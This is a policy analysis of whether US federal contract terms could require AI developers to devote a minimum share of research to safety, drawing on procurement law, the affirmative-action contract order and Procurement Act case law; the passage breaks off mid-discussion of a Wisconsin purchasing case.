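# Federal contract terms as a way to set AI developers' safety research share

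## Federal purchasing and the idea of a safety research floor

The United States government buys artificial intelligence from the companies that build the most capable models, and it attaches conditions to almost everything it buys. Contractors accept requirements on wages, hiring and computer security in order to sell to the government. Can the government go further and dictate how an AI company divides the research that the company funds itself?

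A frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, puts its own money, staff, computing power and automated AI labor into research. Some of that research makes models more capable or cheaper to run, and some is safety research, such as work on detecting dangerous abilities or keeping a model within its instructions. The company's internal research allocation is how it splits its resources between the two. A safety research floor is a binding minimum share for safety research.

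A hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year on research, including $300 million on safety, has a safety share of 3 percent. A 10 percent floor would require it to move $700 million from other projects to safety. If it cut nothing else, it would need about $778 million in new safety funding, because the added spending also raises the total. The same company could meet the floor when its share is measured in dollars but miss it when the share is measured in computing power, so whoever drafts a floor has to choose what to count.

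*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats AI risk as a market failure, since developers do not fully account for the harm their systems may do to others, and lists procurement among four market mechanisms that could help. The paper does not propose a floor, but the economic case for one can build on its argument. If the paper is right, a company left to itself will do less safety research than the public would want, and a minimum share is one blunt way to correct that. A common minimum would also ease the worry that a company acting alone would fall behind its rivals.

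### How a condition gets into a contract

Congress can set contract conditions itself by statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Key Legal Requirements for Executive Agencies in Entering Procurement Contracts* (2015), agencies may not sign certain contracts unless the vendor agrees to subcontract set amounts and percentages of the work to small businesses. A safety research floor would therefore not be the first percentage requirement in federal contracts, but the small-business requirement rests on a statute and divides up work that the government is paying for.

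Without a new statute, the President can issue an executive order under the Procurement Act (the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949), which lets the President set purchasing policy for an economical and efficient system. Courts apply the nexus test to decide whether the order is closely enough tied to economy and efficiency in procurement. The order binds agencies, but it affects a company only through the terms of a contract. The next President can revoke it.

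The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells agencies by memorandum how to carry out the order in their contracts. The FAR Council writes standard clauses for it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments. An agency that needs to act faster can use a class deviation, an authorized departure from the FAR for a whole class of contracts.

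The current rewrite of the FAR has used all of these steps. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14275. OMB issued a memorandum on May 2, 2025, and the FAR Council then posted model text online, which agencies had 30 days to adopt as class deviations, according to the National Law Review. Formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026, when the Council proposed the first permanent rules. These cover 17 parts of the FAR according to OMB (2026), or 20 according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). A second batch came out on September 18, and Wiley expects the last before the year ends (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). In the meantime, nearly every agency has been buying under the deviations.

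An agency could also adopt a safety research floor quickly through a class deviation. Under Subpart 1.4 of the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the head of a civilian agency can approve a class deviation after consulting the chair of an interagency council, and can skip the consultation if the matter is urgent. A deviation cannot override a statute, and an agency that expects to need one permanently should propose a change to the FAR instead.

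The FAR Council says its current rewrite aims to remove text that is not "required by statute or essential to sound procurement", which makes this an awkward time to add a clause about a vendor's research budget. The proposed rules would also have the Council periodically ask the public whether clauses not required by statute or executive order should expire. A safety research floor would face that review if the Council adopted it on its own initiative, but not while an executive order required it.

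An agency can also try to put a floor into a single contract, but under the minimum-needs rule, a solicitation may restrict competition only as far as the agency's needs or a statute require. An agency buying a chatbot for its staff would have to explain why it needs the vendor to devote a minimum share of its budget to safety research, and not just the chatbot. A developer that objected could file a bid protest with the agency, the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims. According to the Congressional Research Service, a timely protest at the Accountability Office often freezes the award automatically, so even a weak protest can delay the purchase. A statute setting the floor would remove the objection, but it is less clear whether an executive order alone would.

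A safety research floor is harder to apply to commercial buying, in which an agency takes a product that the vendor already sells to the public, on close to ordinary terms. Commercial contracts carry fewer government clauses, mostly those that implement a law or executive order or that match normal business practice. Agencies may not use cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial items, so officials generally see a price and have little reason to examine the seller's accounts, which a floor would require. The rules proposed in June 2026 include tables of the clauses that belong in commercial contracts and subcontracts, and a floor missing from those tables would leave out much of the market for ready-made AI.

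The other is the "other transaction" agreement, a flexible deal that Congress allows some agencies, above all the Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense), to use for research and prototypes. The FAR does not cover these agreements, so a new FAR clause would not apply to them. An agency could still negotiate the same promise into one, with fewer procurement rules to follow.

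### Entry ticket, promise or bonus

An agency that has the authority and wants the 10 percent floor could make it an eligibility condition. The invented developer, at 3 percent, then could not compete until it reached 10 percent. The agency could instead use a performance clause, under which the developer wins the contract first and promises to reach 10 percent while it runs. Or it could use a scoring preference, which gives extra credit to bidders with a higher safety share.

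Under an eligibility condition, the agency may find that no good vendor qualifies. A performance clause avoids that problem, but the agency must monitor the vendor for years and be willing to act on a breach. A scoring preference is the least burdensome option and the weakest. It is not strictly a floor, because it sets no binding minimum. Agencies must judge offers only on the factors listed in the solicitation, and a developer with a low safety research share and an excellent model could still score highest.

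### What happens to a company that falls short

Before awarding any contract, the contracting officer must determine that the company is fit to hold it, which is called a responsibility determination. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.104-1 General standards* requires, among other things, adequate finances, a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics, and eligibility under other applicable laws and regulations. None of the standards covers how a company spends its research budget. An officer could hardly interpret "business ethics" to require spending 10 percent of that budget on safety, but could enforce a floor if another valid rule had already made it a condition of eligibility.

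During the contract, the agency can terminate for default if the company breaks its promise. It can also terminate for convenience if the company has done nothing wrong, but the government then pays a settlement. Termination ends only that one contract, and it leaves the agency without the model, so officials who depend on the service may prefer to overlook a shortfall in safety research.

Debarment goes further and bars a company from new contracts across the executive branch for a set period. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.406-2* lists willful failure to perform a contract as a cause, so a developer that signed a performance clause and then deliberately ignored it could be debarred. A developer that tried to comply but fell short would face less risk. *Subpart 9.4* of the regulation allows debarment only to protect the government, never to punish, and officials should consider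 factors such as whether the company reported and fixed the problem.

Debarment also has exceptions that matter for AI. Agencies may continue existing contracts, though they generally may not extend them, and an agency head can make an exception for a compelling reason. Other contractors may not give a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000, except for commercially available off-the-shelf items, and a standard AI subscription would often qualify. A debarred developer might therefore lose its agency customers but keep selling the same product to those agencies' contractors.

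The False Claims Act makes a company liable for knowingly making false claims for federal payment. Suppose a contract requires the developer to certify each year that 10 percent of its research spending went to safety, and the developer certifies 10 percent when its accounts show 4. Any invoices it sends after that may be false claims, even if the AI service ran perfectly. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not honest mistakes. In a 2023 case against the grocery chain SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that this depends on what the company itself believed, so an internal email admitting that a project was not really safety research could be damaging evidence.

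The falsehood must also be material, meaning it has a natural tendency to influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court made this a demanding test. An agency cannot make a term material just by labeling it a condition of payment, and if officials knowingly keep paying in full despite a breach, that is strong evidence the breach was not material. A floor that agencies quietly waived whenever they needed the model would become hard to enforce this way.

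A company that loses such a case pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. That loss is hard to determine when the chatbot works and only the research mix is wrong, and courts have not measured such losses consistently. Whistleblowers can sue in the government's name and keep part of the recovery, usually 15 to 30 percent. Whistleblower suits could matter more for a research floor than for most clauses, since the company's own researchers and finance staff are the most likely to notice that a reported safety share is false.

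### Three degrees of reach

How much a floor requires depends more on what the percentage applies to than on the percentage itself. Suppose the hypothetical developer has a federal contract worth $200 million a year, $20 million of which pays for research the agency ordered.

At the first degree, the floor covers only the contracted work. A 10 percent floor on a $20 million contract would require $2 million of safety research. Such a clause is easy to defend because the government is deciding how to use its own money, but it barely changes how the company allocates its internal research.

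At the second degree, the floor covers the whole contracting company. This entity-wide condition applies to all of the company's operations, whether or not they serve the contract. It produces the $1 billion safety budget in the earlier example, and almost all of that money comes from sources other than the government. A floor needs at least this much reach to change what frontier developers study, but legal problems also begin at this degree.

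The third degree covers affiliates and suppliers. Affiliates are companies under common control, such as a parent and its subsidiaries. Leaving them out would let a developer avoid the floor by setting up a small subsidiary to hold the federal contract and keeping its laboratories elsewhere in the group. If a sister company spends $5 billion a year on AI research, counting it adds $500 million to what the floor requires. Drafters would reach suppliers through flow-down, which requires the main contractor to put a contract term into its subcontracts. A draft AI clause from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, already goes some way toward this. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *AI for GSA Contractors*, interprets the clause to mean that a contractor might be responsible for its AI provider's compliance even if it only uses the AI to do the work.

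Debarment already applies to a whole company, including every division, unless the decision is narrower. Officials can also extend it to affiliates that they name and notify. But debarment only determines whom the government will deal with, and does not regulate how a company in good standing runs the rest of its business.

### Who has proposed using contracts this way

The general idea of enforcing AI safety through purchasing is a few years old. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Schoemaker (2024) recommended procurement rules that would hold suppliers to AI risk standards, as earlier rules had done for cybersecurity. This was partly because companies often extend practices they adopt for federal customers to their commercial business. That reasoning holds for a security procedure, which a company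 can build once and use everywhere, but not for a research share. A clause setting a research share would cover very little unless it applied to the whole company from the start.

The Institute for Law & AI made the fullest legal case in July 2024, in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The memo surveys powers that the executive branch could use to track and license advanced AI without new legislation. Courts have applied a "lenient" standard to presidential purchasing orders, and the institute thought they would probably uphold an order putting AI safety conditions into all AI-related federal contracts. It sketched a FAR clause that would forbid contractors from publishing a sufficiently advanced model before a safety review, and compared it with existing clauses that make sellers of refrigerators and air conditioners track ozone-depleting chemicals. It was more doubtful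 about grants, where Congress holds most of the power to set conditions.

That optimism calls for some caution. The memo's introduction does not estimate the odds of a successful lawsuit against any of the powers it covers, because too much would depend on the details. A condition on a developer's whole research budget is also less closely related to the government's purchase than a condition on how the developer builds and releases the kind of model it sells to the government.

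The institute also named the main gap, which is that a company can forgo federal money. The hypothetical developer would have to redirect $700 million a year to keep a $200 million contract, and might well give up the contract. The memo suggests forbidding contractors to do business with companies that break the conditions, so that a developer that refused the conditions would lose private customers too. The institute called this "novel and aggressive" but thought it would probably hold up in court. The ban would greatly extend the third degree of reach, to companies that never signed anything with the government.

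Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a narrower proposal on May 11, 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model raised alarm about AI-assisted cyberattacks. In *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the group's president, Brad Carson, urged President Trump to make federal contracts conditional on a completed safety evaluation and approval for release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would develop the evaluation methods. Reuters, in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026), described the proposal as withholding contracts from models that fail review.

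The letter specifies which companies to cover, as a floor would also have to do. Americans for Responsible Innovation would target developers instead of individual models: those that spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past 12 months, or frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. It would count affiliates together so that no company could avoid coverage by restructuring. Carson also urged the President to work with Congress to put the system into statute, because the next administration could easily reverse an order. A reversal would undermine a floor more than a one-off test, since research programs take years and a company that expects the rule to be dropped will be less willing to hire for them.

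The AI Now Institute argues in *Condition Future Federal Investment in AI on Guarantees for the Public* that Congress can attach enforceable conditions to all public investment in AI. Nobody appears to have proposed a minimum safety research share as a term of federal contracts, and such a floor would extend these proposals considerably. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have the government test a model before release, and the Institute for Law & AI would regulate how a developer builds and publishes one. Under a floor, the government would also influence what the developer studies.

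## The affirmative-action order and its reversal

For nearly sixty years, companies with federal contracts had to follow federal hiring rules even in offices and plants that did no government work. The rules came from a presidential order and a standard contract clause, which makes them the closest precedent for an entity-wide condition on research. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a year later his administration began adding a clause with the opposite aim to contracts.

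### How a contract clause became a company-wide plan

Presidents have barred contractors from discriminating by race since 1941, but the early orders included few means of enforcement. President Eisenhower's 1953 order set up a committee to receive complaints and advise agencies, according to The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be A Vehicle For Social Change* (2022). President Kennedy replaced it in March 1961 with Executive Order 10925, under which contractors also promised "affirmative action", meaning active steps to ensure that they hired and treated people without regard to race, creed, color or national origin. The promise began with the words "In connection with the performance of work under this contract", so a company could argue that it covered only the people doing government work.

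The clause in President Johnson's Executive Order 11246, of September 1965, began instead with "During the performance of this contract". Those words set how long the duty lasts, not which employees it covers. The order also let the Secretary of Labor exempt facilities unconnected to the contract, which would have been pointless if the clause had applied only to contract work.

According to the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), which repealed the program's regulations, a nonconstruction contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000 had to write an affirmative action program for each of its establishments. A manufacturer with twenty plants had to write programs covering all twenty, even if only one plant filled the government's order.

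In each plan, the company sorted its employees into job groups and compared the share of women and minorities in each group with their share of the qualified people it could hire or promote. If a group fell short, the company set a placement goal at least equal to that second share. For example, if minorities made up 8 percent of a plant's technicians but 15 percent of the qualified people it could have chosen, the plant would aim to fill at least 15 percent of its technician openings with minority candidates, and its plan would list practical steps toward that goal.

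A company did not break the rules simply by missing a goal. Under the regulations, goals were explicitly not quotas, and officials looked at whether the company had made good-faith efforts. A safety research floor would be stricter, because a developer at 9 percent would breach a 10 percent floor however hard it had tried.

The government set goals for construction contractors. The goal for women was 6.9 percent of the hours worked in each trade, and the goals for minorities varied by area. These goals applied to all of a contractor's construction work in the area, including jobs for private customers. The program thus applied a percentage to work that no agency was paying for, as a research floor would. It also shows how such numbers can become outdated, since the Labor Department set the 6.9 percent goal in 1978 and the $50,000 threshold in 1968 and never updated either.

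The department's contract compliance office enforced the plans through reviews. A contractor had 30 days to hand over its plan on request, and a disputed case went to an administrative law judge and then to a review board within the department. The government could publish the company's name, cancel its contracts or debar it. The regulations also allowed back pay for victims of discrimination, which was not among the sanctions listed in the order. From fiscal year 2020 on, the office issued more than 40 notices of violation to contractors that had failed to analyze their workforce or to act on a shortage of minority employees. In some of these cases, the office did not allege that discrimination had caused the shortage.

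Critics said that this pressure turned goals into quotas anyway. Laurence Silberman, who had helped design the system at the Labor Department, made that complaint in a 1977 newspaper article. An attorney for contractors told the department that several dozen major corporations were "just 'hitting the numbers'". Supporters replied that the rules only made companies look for gaps and remove the barriers behind them. A research floor would also encourage developers to just hit the number, and this would be harder to detect, since a developer can relabel a project as safety research more easily than it can misreport whom it hired.

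### Which parts of a company the rules covered

The order covered all of a company's sites by default, and the company had to justify leaving any out. Under 41 CFR 60-1.5, the director of the compliance office could exempt a facility that was "in all respects separate and distinct" from the contract work, as long as the exemption did not undermine the order. A frontier developer would struggle to win a similar waiver for its main laboratories, because they build the model that the agency is buying. It would have a better case for a unit such as a robotics group with its own staff and computers.

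For corporate groups, the Labor Department used what it called the "single entity" test. It considered five factors:

- whether the companies had common ownership
- whether they shared directors or officers
- whether one had day-to-day control over the other
- whether their personnel policies came from a common source
- whether their operations depended on each other

If the answers indicated that a parent company and its subsidiary were a single business, the parent could have to prepare affirmative-action plans because of the subsidiary's contract, even if the parent had no federal contract itself.

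The test would probably apply to a developer that put its federal contract in a small subsidiary, if the subsidiary shared the parent's executives and sold the parent's model. The case would be harder if one investor owned an AI laboratory and a car maker that have separate managers. Drafters would have to decide whether to count the car maker's research on driver assistance in the total.

Under rules like these, a small contract could bring a very large employer into the program. The Congressional Research Service, in *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* (2012), estimated that about 22 percent of US workers worked for employers subject to such presidential requirements.

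### Why a court upheld the Philadelphia Plan

The main legal test came from the Philadelphia Plan, a much narrower program that the Labor Department issued under Executive Order 11246 in 1969. It covered federally funded construction contracts above $500,000 in the Philadelphia area. Before winning a contract, bidders had to commit to goals for minority employment in six trades. The goals rose each year. For ironworkers, the range went from 5–9 percent in 1970 to 22–26 percent in 1973. The department had found that minority workers were scarce in these trades because the unions had excluded them.

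Contractors sued, arguing that the President had no authority for the plan. In *Contractors Association of Eastern Pennsylvania v. Secretary of Labor* (1971), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit disagreed. It relied on Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 framework, under which the President's power is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorized the action.

The court found that Congress had implicitly given the President general authority to protect federal interests in projects it funded. Presidents from Roosevelt to Johnson had put antidiscrimination terms into contracts, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, and Congress had kept funding the programs those terms covered. The court also identified a specific federal interest in avoiding delays and higher costs on buildings the government was paying for, which discrimination could cause by shrinking the pool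 of available workers. On this view the President was acting as a careful customer rather than imposing social policy on the country at large.

The contractors also cited Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main law against employment discrimination, which says that nothing in it requires employers to give preferential treatment because of a workforce imbalance. The court replied that this provision limited only what Title VII itself could require and left the government free to ask for more through its contracts.

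That reasoning would help a safety research floor, because a statute that does not require something does not necessarily forbid it as a contract term. But in 1977 the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects genuine seniority systems, and two appeals courts then ruled that the executive order could not make those systems unlawful. A presidential floor would face the same problem if Congress passed an AI law that expressly left research budgets to the companies.

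The 1971 decision was also narrower than the program that developed around it. The judges approved goals for six trades in one city, on federally assisted projects, after an official finding of exclusion. They did not decide whether a small contract could justify hiring plans at every office a company owned. Ten years later, in *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman*, another appeals court refused to extend the order to an insurer that had no federal contract of its own.

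Congress later strengthened the program but did not protect it from revocation. In 1972 the Senate voted down amendments by Senator Sam Ervin that would have curbed hiring goals. Congress also passed a provision, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-17, that entitles an employer with a recently approved affirmative-action plan to a hearing before the government can withhold a contract on equal-employment grounds. National Nurses United, a union, later argued that this provision had given the affirmative-action duties statutory status, so the executive branch could not abolish them on its own. The Department of Labor rejected the argument, reasoning that Congress does not confer authority on a program merely by mentioning it.

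When the Third Circuit ruled, presidents had been issuing orders on contractors' hiring for thirty years, and Congress had been paying for the results. A required minimum share for safety research would start without that support, because there is no comparable history of orders about how contractors divide their own research budgets.

### Whether the duties changed hiring

Economists have studied the program by comparing contractors with other companies in the workforce reports that large employers file with the government each year. In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* (1984), Jonathan Leonard compared more than 68,000 establishments in 1974 and 1980, adjusting for factors such as size, growth, industry and region. Minority and female employment grew faster at contractors. He estimated that the program had raised contractors' demand for Black men, relative to white men, by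 about 6.5 percent. Establishments that had undergone a compliance review showed larger gains for Black workers, which suggests that enforcement had an effect beyond that of the clause alone.

In *What Promises Are Worth* (1985), Leonard also found that companies routinely promised more in their plans than they delivered, but that those with higher goals later hired more women and minorities. The goals therefore helped predict hiring, even though contractors did not treat them as strict quotas.

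Companies choose whether to become contractors, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that a statistical adjustment misses. Fidan Ana Kurtulus reduced this problem by following the same companies as they gained and lost contractor status. Her 2016 study, *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women*, covered more than 100,000 large private firms from 1973 to 2003 and found that the main beneficiaries of affirmative action were Black and Native American women and men. Her 2012 study of skilled, well-paid occupations found that the gains at contractors came mostly before and early in the Reagan administration, and again in the decade after 1991. The order remained in force throughout, so its effect seems to have depended on political conditions as well as on its text.

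The most relevant evidence for a research floor concerns companies that stopped being contractors. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller compared establishments that came under the rules, and left them, at different times. Five years after an establishment first became subject to the rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the rules no longer applied. Miller argues that this happened partly because the rules led employers to invest in better ways of screening applicants, which they had no reason to discard later.

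A temporary contract duty can therefore change what a company does after the contract ends, although the effect was modest, at 0.8 points over five years. Some of the lasting change may have had other causes, since former contractors still had to obey Title VII and may have expected to bid again.

How far the finding extends to research depends on what a floor would lead developers to build. A good method for testing a model's dangerous abilities is like a good method for screening applicants, in that the company pays most of the cost once and may find it useful afterward. A safety research team costs money every year. If the contract was the only reason for hiring the team, a developer that left federal work could move its members to other projects the next month. Miller's result supports the hope that tools and habits would outlast a floor, but it provides little evidence about whether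 the spending share would.

### The revocation and the new certification

On January 21, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14173, which revoked Johnson's order and told the Labor Department to stop enforcing affirmative action immediately. Contractors could keep following the old rules for 90 days. The department took much longer to repeal its regulations. It proposed the repeal in July 2025, received 917 comments and made the repeal effective on October 26, 2026. By then the rules had been without force for well over a year, because the department treated the revocation of Johnson's order as sufficient reason to end them.

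The department also concluded that the hiring goals were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to make decisions by race and sex. That objection does not apply to a research floor, which concerns how a company divides its research budget. But another of the department's conclusions was that Congress had not authorized the affirmative-action requirements, and opponents of a research floor would say the same about it.

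Executive Order 14173 ended the old duty and required every contractor to certify that it does not operate "any programs promoting DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) that violate federal antidiscrimination law. The US District Court for the District of Maryland quotes this wording in its opinion in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*. The government can enforce the certification through the False Claims Act. On its face, "any programs" includes those in parts of the company that do no federal work, so the order kept the broad reach of the Johnson program but reversed its aim.

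The Maryland court blocked parts of the order in February 2025. A year later, the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit permanently lifted that injunction. Pillsbury's *Fourth Circuit Anti-DEI Executive Orders Likely Not Facially Unconstitutional* explains that the appeals court looked at the order's plain text and left contractors free to challenge particular agency actions. The plaintiffs dropped their case in June 2026, citing the government's assurance, which the court had accepted, that the certification does not expand existing discrimination law, according to HR Law Watch's *Two Recent Court Decisions Shape the Trump Administration’s DEI Executive Orders* (2026).

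Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Court Reaffirms Earlier Decision Granting Nationwide Injunction* reports that a federal court in Illinois barred the Labor Department from enforcing the certification and later reaffirmed that decision. In June 2026 a Seattle court stopped agencies from imposing related conditions on grants to a group of cities and counties. HR Law Watch says the judge found no statutory authority for the conditions and no apparent connection between them and the grant programs. The President cannot rely on the Procurement Act for grants, and the decision suggests that a research floor would be easier to challenge in a grant than in a purchasing contract.

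### The 2026 contract clause

Executive Order 14398 of March 26, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026), moved from a certification to a standard contract clause. The clause bars contractors from treating people differently by race or ethnicity in hiring, contracting, training programs or the "allocation or deployment of an entity's resources". Contractors must open their books and records to the agency and report subcontractors that they know, or could reasonably know, may be breaking the rule. The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, and a breach can lead to contract termination and debarment. Contractors also acknowledge that, under the False Claims Act, compliance is material to payment.

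Much of this wording, including the provision on access to accounts, could be used almost unchanged in a research floor. The wording on resource allocation is especially close, but it imposes a lighter duty. A company can comply by not using race as a criterion and otherwise spend its money however it likes, while a floor would require it to spend a minimum share on safety research.

The FAR Council issued its guidance on April 17, according to the National Law Review's *Legal Challenge Mounted to New Anti-DEI Executive Order Targeting Federal Contractors* (2026). Agencies had to put the clause into new solicitations from April 24, less than a month after the President signed the order. Morgan Lewis' *Gov Con Update* (2026) reports that the clause generally covers contracts and subcontracts above $15,000 if the delivery or work takes place in the United States. The Council introduced the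 clause through a deviation from the FAR.

The order's economic argument is that race-conscious programs shrink the pool of available labor and that contractors pass the resulting costs on to the government. In 1971 the Third Circuit accepted nearly the same argument in support of minority hiring goals. A president who wanted a research floor could probably make a similar argument, for example that unsafe models cause costly failures in government systems. A successor could then justify the opposite rule by arguing that mandatory safety spending raises the price of AI.

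University and minority business groups sued over the clause in April 2026. They argued that it restricts free speech and that the False Claims Act provision exceeds the President's power under the Procurement Act. On October 14, Judge Adam Abelson in Maryland declined to block the order while the case proceeds. He held that the order forbids only intentional discrimination by race or ethnicity, which is already illegal (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*, Reuters). The government could not defend a research floor on that ground, because no federal law already requires developers to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety.

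The groups lost their motion, but their lawyers say the ruling confirmed that the order reaches only the work a contractor performs under the specific contract containing the clause. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Executive Order 14398 Targets Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities in Federal Contracts*, had pointed out in the spring that the clause's opening words, "In connection with the performance of work under this contract", might limit it in this way. Kennedy's 1961 order used the same words. If the lawyers are right, anyone drafting an entity-wide floor should avoid that opening and state explicitly that the duty covers research no contract pays for.

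A second suit, by 19 states and the District of Columbia, is pending in the same court. According to Ogletree Deakins, the plaintiffs challenge the agencies' implementation of the order rather than the order itself, arguing among other things that the agencies skipped the required public comment and wrote terms too vague to follow. Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO* reports that the government has asked the court to dismiss the case. If the states win on public comment, a future administration could find it harder to introduce a safety research floor by class deviation.

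### What a successor can do with the same power

The Johnson program shows that a president can impose duties on a contractor's whole company by executive order, and that those duties can last for decades, but only as long as later presidents leave them in place. Reversals can also come sooner. In September 2020 President Trump restricted the diversity training that contractors could give their employees, and President Biden revoked that order four months later, on his first day in office.

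Developers subject to a research floor would have to consider that a later president might reverse its purpose rather than just repeal it. The president could keep the reporting duties and the access to accounts but replace the minimum with a ban on kinds of safety work the administration disliked, such as training models to refuse certain requests. A company that had built a large safety program to meet the minimum might then have to dismantle part of it to comply with the ban, and officials could identify the banned work from the detailed records the company had kept to prove compliance.

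Contracts already in force would offer only limited protection. For the 2026 clause, the FAR Council told agencies to seek each contractor's agreement to amend existing contracts by July 24. A contractor could refuse, but Morgan Lewis notes that the contracting officer could then consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs, which might lead to termination.

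## Wage, price and vaccine orders under the Procurement Act

Presidents have used the Procurement Act to influence contractors' prices, wages, union notices and vaccinations, and courts have had little text for judging whether they went too far. Section 121(a) allows the President to issue "policies and directives" that he or she "considers necessary to carry out this subtitle", as long as they are consistent with it. Under section 101, the subtitle's purpose is to provide the government with "an economical and efficient system" for activities such as buying goods and services.

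Neither section mentions wages, health or research, so the dispute is over how to read the two together. On the broad reading, the President may adopt any purchasing policy closely enough tied to economy and efficiency. On the narrow reading, section 101 only explains why Congress passed the law, and the President must identify another provision of the Act that the policy carries out. The broad reading prevailed for about forty years, but several appeals courts have rejected it since 2022.

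### Price standards and the close nexus

In November 1978, with inflation high, President Carter told the Council on Wage and Price Stability to set voluntary standards for the whole economy. Companies were supposed to keep price increases half a percentage point below their own recent averages and raise pay by no more than 7 percent a year. But a company that wanted a federal contract above $5 million had to certify that it complied. If the council later found that it hadn't complied, the agency could terminate the contract and the company could become ineligible for future ones. Officials could waive these penalties if the product was essential to national security or public safety and nobody else could supply it. They expected the program to cover about $50 billion of federal purchasing, or 65 to 70 percent of the total.

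Justice Department lawyers had approved the plan less than two weeks earlier in *Memorandum Opinion for the Director, Council on Wage and Price Stability* (1978). Labor unions sued and won in the trial court. Six of nine D.C. Circuit judges then reversed that decision in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). The case, usually called *Kahn*, became the main source of the nexus test.

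The majority read "economy" and "efficiency" broadly, to cover quality and suitability as well as price. It also gave weight to the fact that earlier presidents had used contracts to combat race and age discrimination and Congress had not stopped them. An order still had to serve the Act's two values, and the majority found a "sufficiently close nexus" between those values and Carter's program.

The trial judge had worried that agencies would have to turn down a low bidder that broke the standards and pay more to one that followed them. The D.C. Circuit accepted that this would sometimes happen, but reasoned that agencies negotiated much of what they bought, including almost all military purchases, and that the standards would directly hold down negotiated prices. If the program slowed inflation, the government would also pay less later. The judges did not ask for figures showing that the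 savings would exceed the costs.

Carter's order covered all of a contractor's wages and prices, not just those on government work, as the Congressional Research Service points out. *Kahn* is therefore good authority for a numerical rule that applies to a whole company. The government's saving was unusually direct, though, because a company that limited its prices would charge the government less. The link between a developer's research budget and the price or quality of what an agency buys is less direct.

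The unions also argued that the standards were compulsory in practice, and that the council's statute did not authorize compulsory controls. The court replied that the President was relying on the Procurement Act instead. It also said the standards were not compulsory, because nobody has a right to a government contract and companies that disliked the terms did not have to bid.

The majority that upheld the order wrote that it was not giving the President a "blank check", and two of its members wrote separately to stress how close the nexus was in this case. Judge George MacKinnon, dissenting, argued that Congress had passed the Act in 1949 to fix a disorderly supply system with duplicated purchases and no central management. He warned that the majority's theory would let a president pursue almost any social goal by imagining some eventual benefit to the economy. His view had little influence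 for decades, but the judges who ruled against the vaccine mandate reasoned similarly.

The test proved easy to pass. In 2001 President George W. Bush required companies with contracts above $100,000 to post notices at all their facilities telling employees that they could not be forced to join a union or to pay dues for costs unrelated to representing them. The order's stated reason was that workers who know their rights are more productive. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003) under what it called *Kahn*'s "lenient standards", while conceding that the link "may seem attenuated" and that one could argue "with a straight face" that the notices would have the opposite effect. Bush's order, like Carter's, applied well beyond the contracted work. But a poster costs very little, so the case is weak support for a rule that would make a company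 move hundreds of millions of dollars.

### An insurer without a federal contract

The government has lost under the nexus test when a rule reached too far down the supply chain. In October 1977, officials told Liberty Mutual that it was a subcontractor under President Johnson's affirmative-action order because it sold workers' compensation insurance to federal contractors. State laws required those contractors to insure their workers, so officials reasoned that the insurance was necessary to the government's work. Liberty Mutual had written no policies for federal agencies in the period at issue and had not signed a contract containing the antidiscrimination clause.

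In *Liberty Mutual Insurance Company v. Friedman* (1981), the Fourth Circuit agreed that the Labor Department's definition of a subcontractor covered the insurer, but held that the Procurement Act did not allow the department to apply the order that widely. The court called the connection between the rule and the government's costs "simply too attenuated". To make that connection, one had to suppose that insurers discriminated, that discrimination raised their costs, that they passed these costs on in premiums, and that the premiums raised the price of federal contracts. Nobody had shown what part of a contract's price went to this insurance, or that insurers had deliberately excluded minorities. The policies also covered federal and private work without distinguishing between them.

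The judges contrasted this with the Philadelphia Plan, which rested on official findings of exclusion. They did not say that every order needs such findings, and the Congressional Research Service reports that later courts have generally not required them. The service thinks the other part of the holding survives, so that a president cannot use the Act to regulate companies Congress did not have in mind when it passed the law.

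A developer that sells its model directly to an agency could rely little on *Liberty Mutual*. A company that supplies the developer's computers would have a better argument, and so would a private customer that the Institute for Law & AI's proposal would bar from dealing with companies that break the conditions.

### Purchasing as a form of regulation

An order can pass the nexus test and still be illegal because it conflicts with another statute. This principle comes partly from a case about Wisconsin, which refused to buy from any company that federal courts had found, three times in five years, to have violated the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions and strikes. Each ban lasted three years. Wisconsin banned Gould Inc. in 1982 for violations by divisions that were all outside the state and that the company no longer owned.

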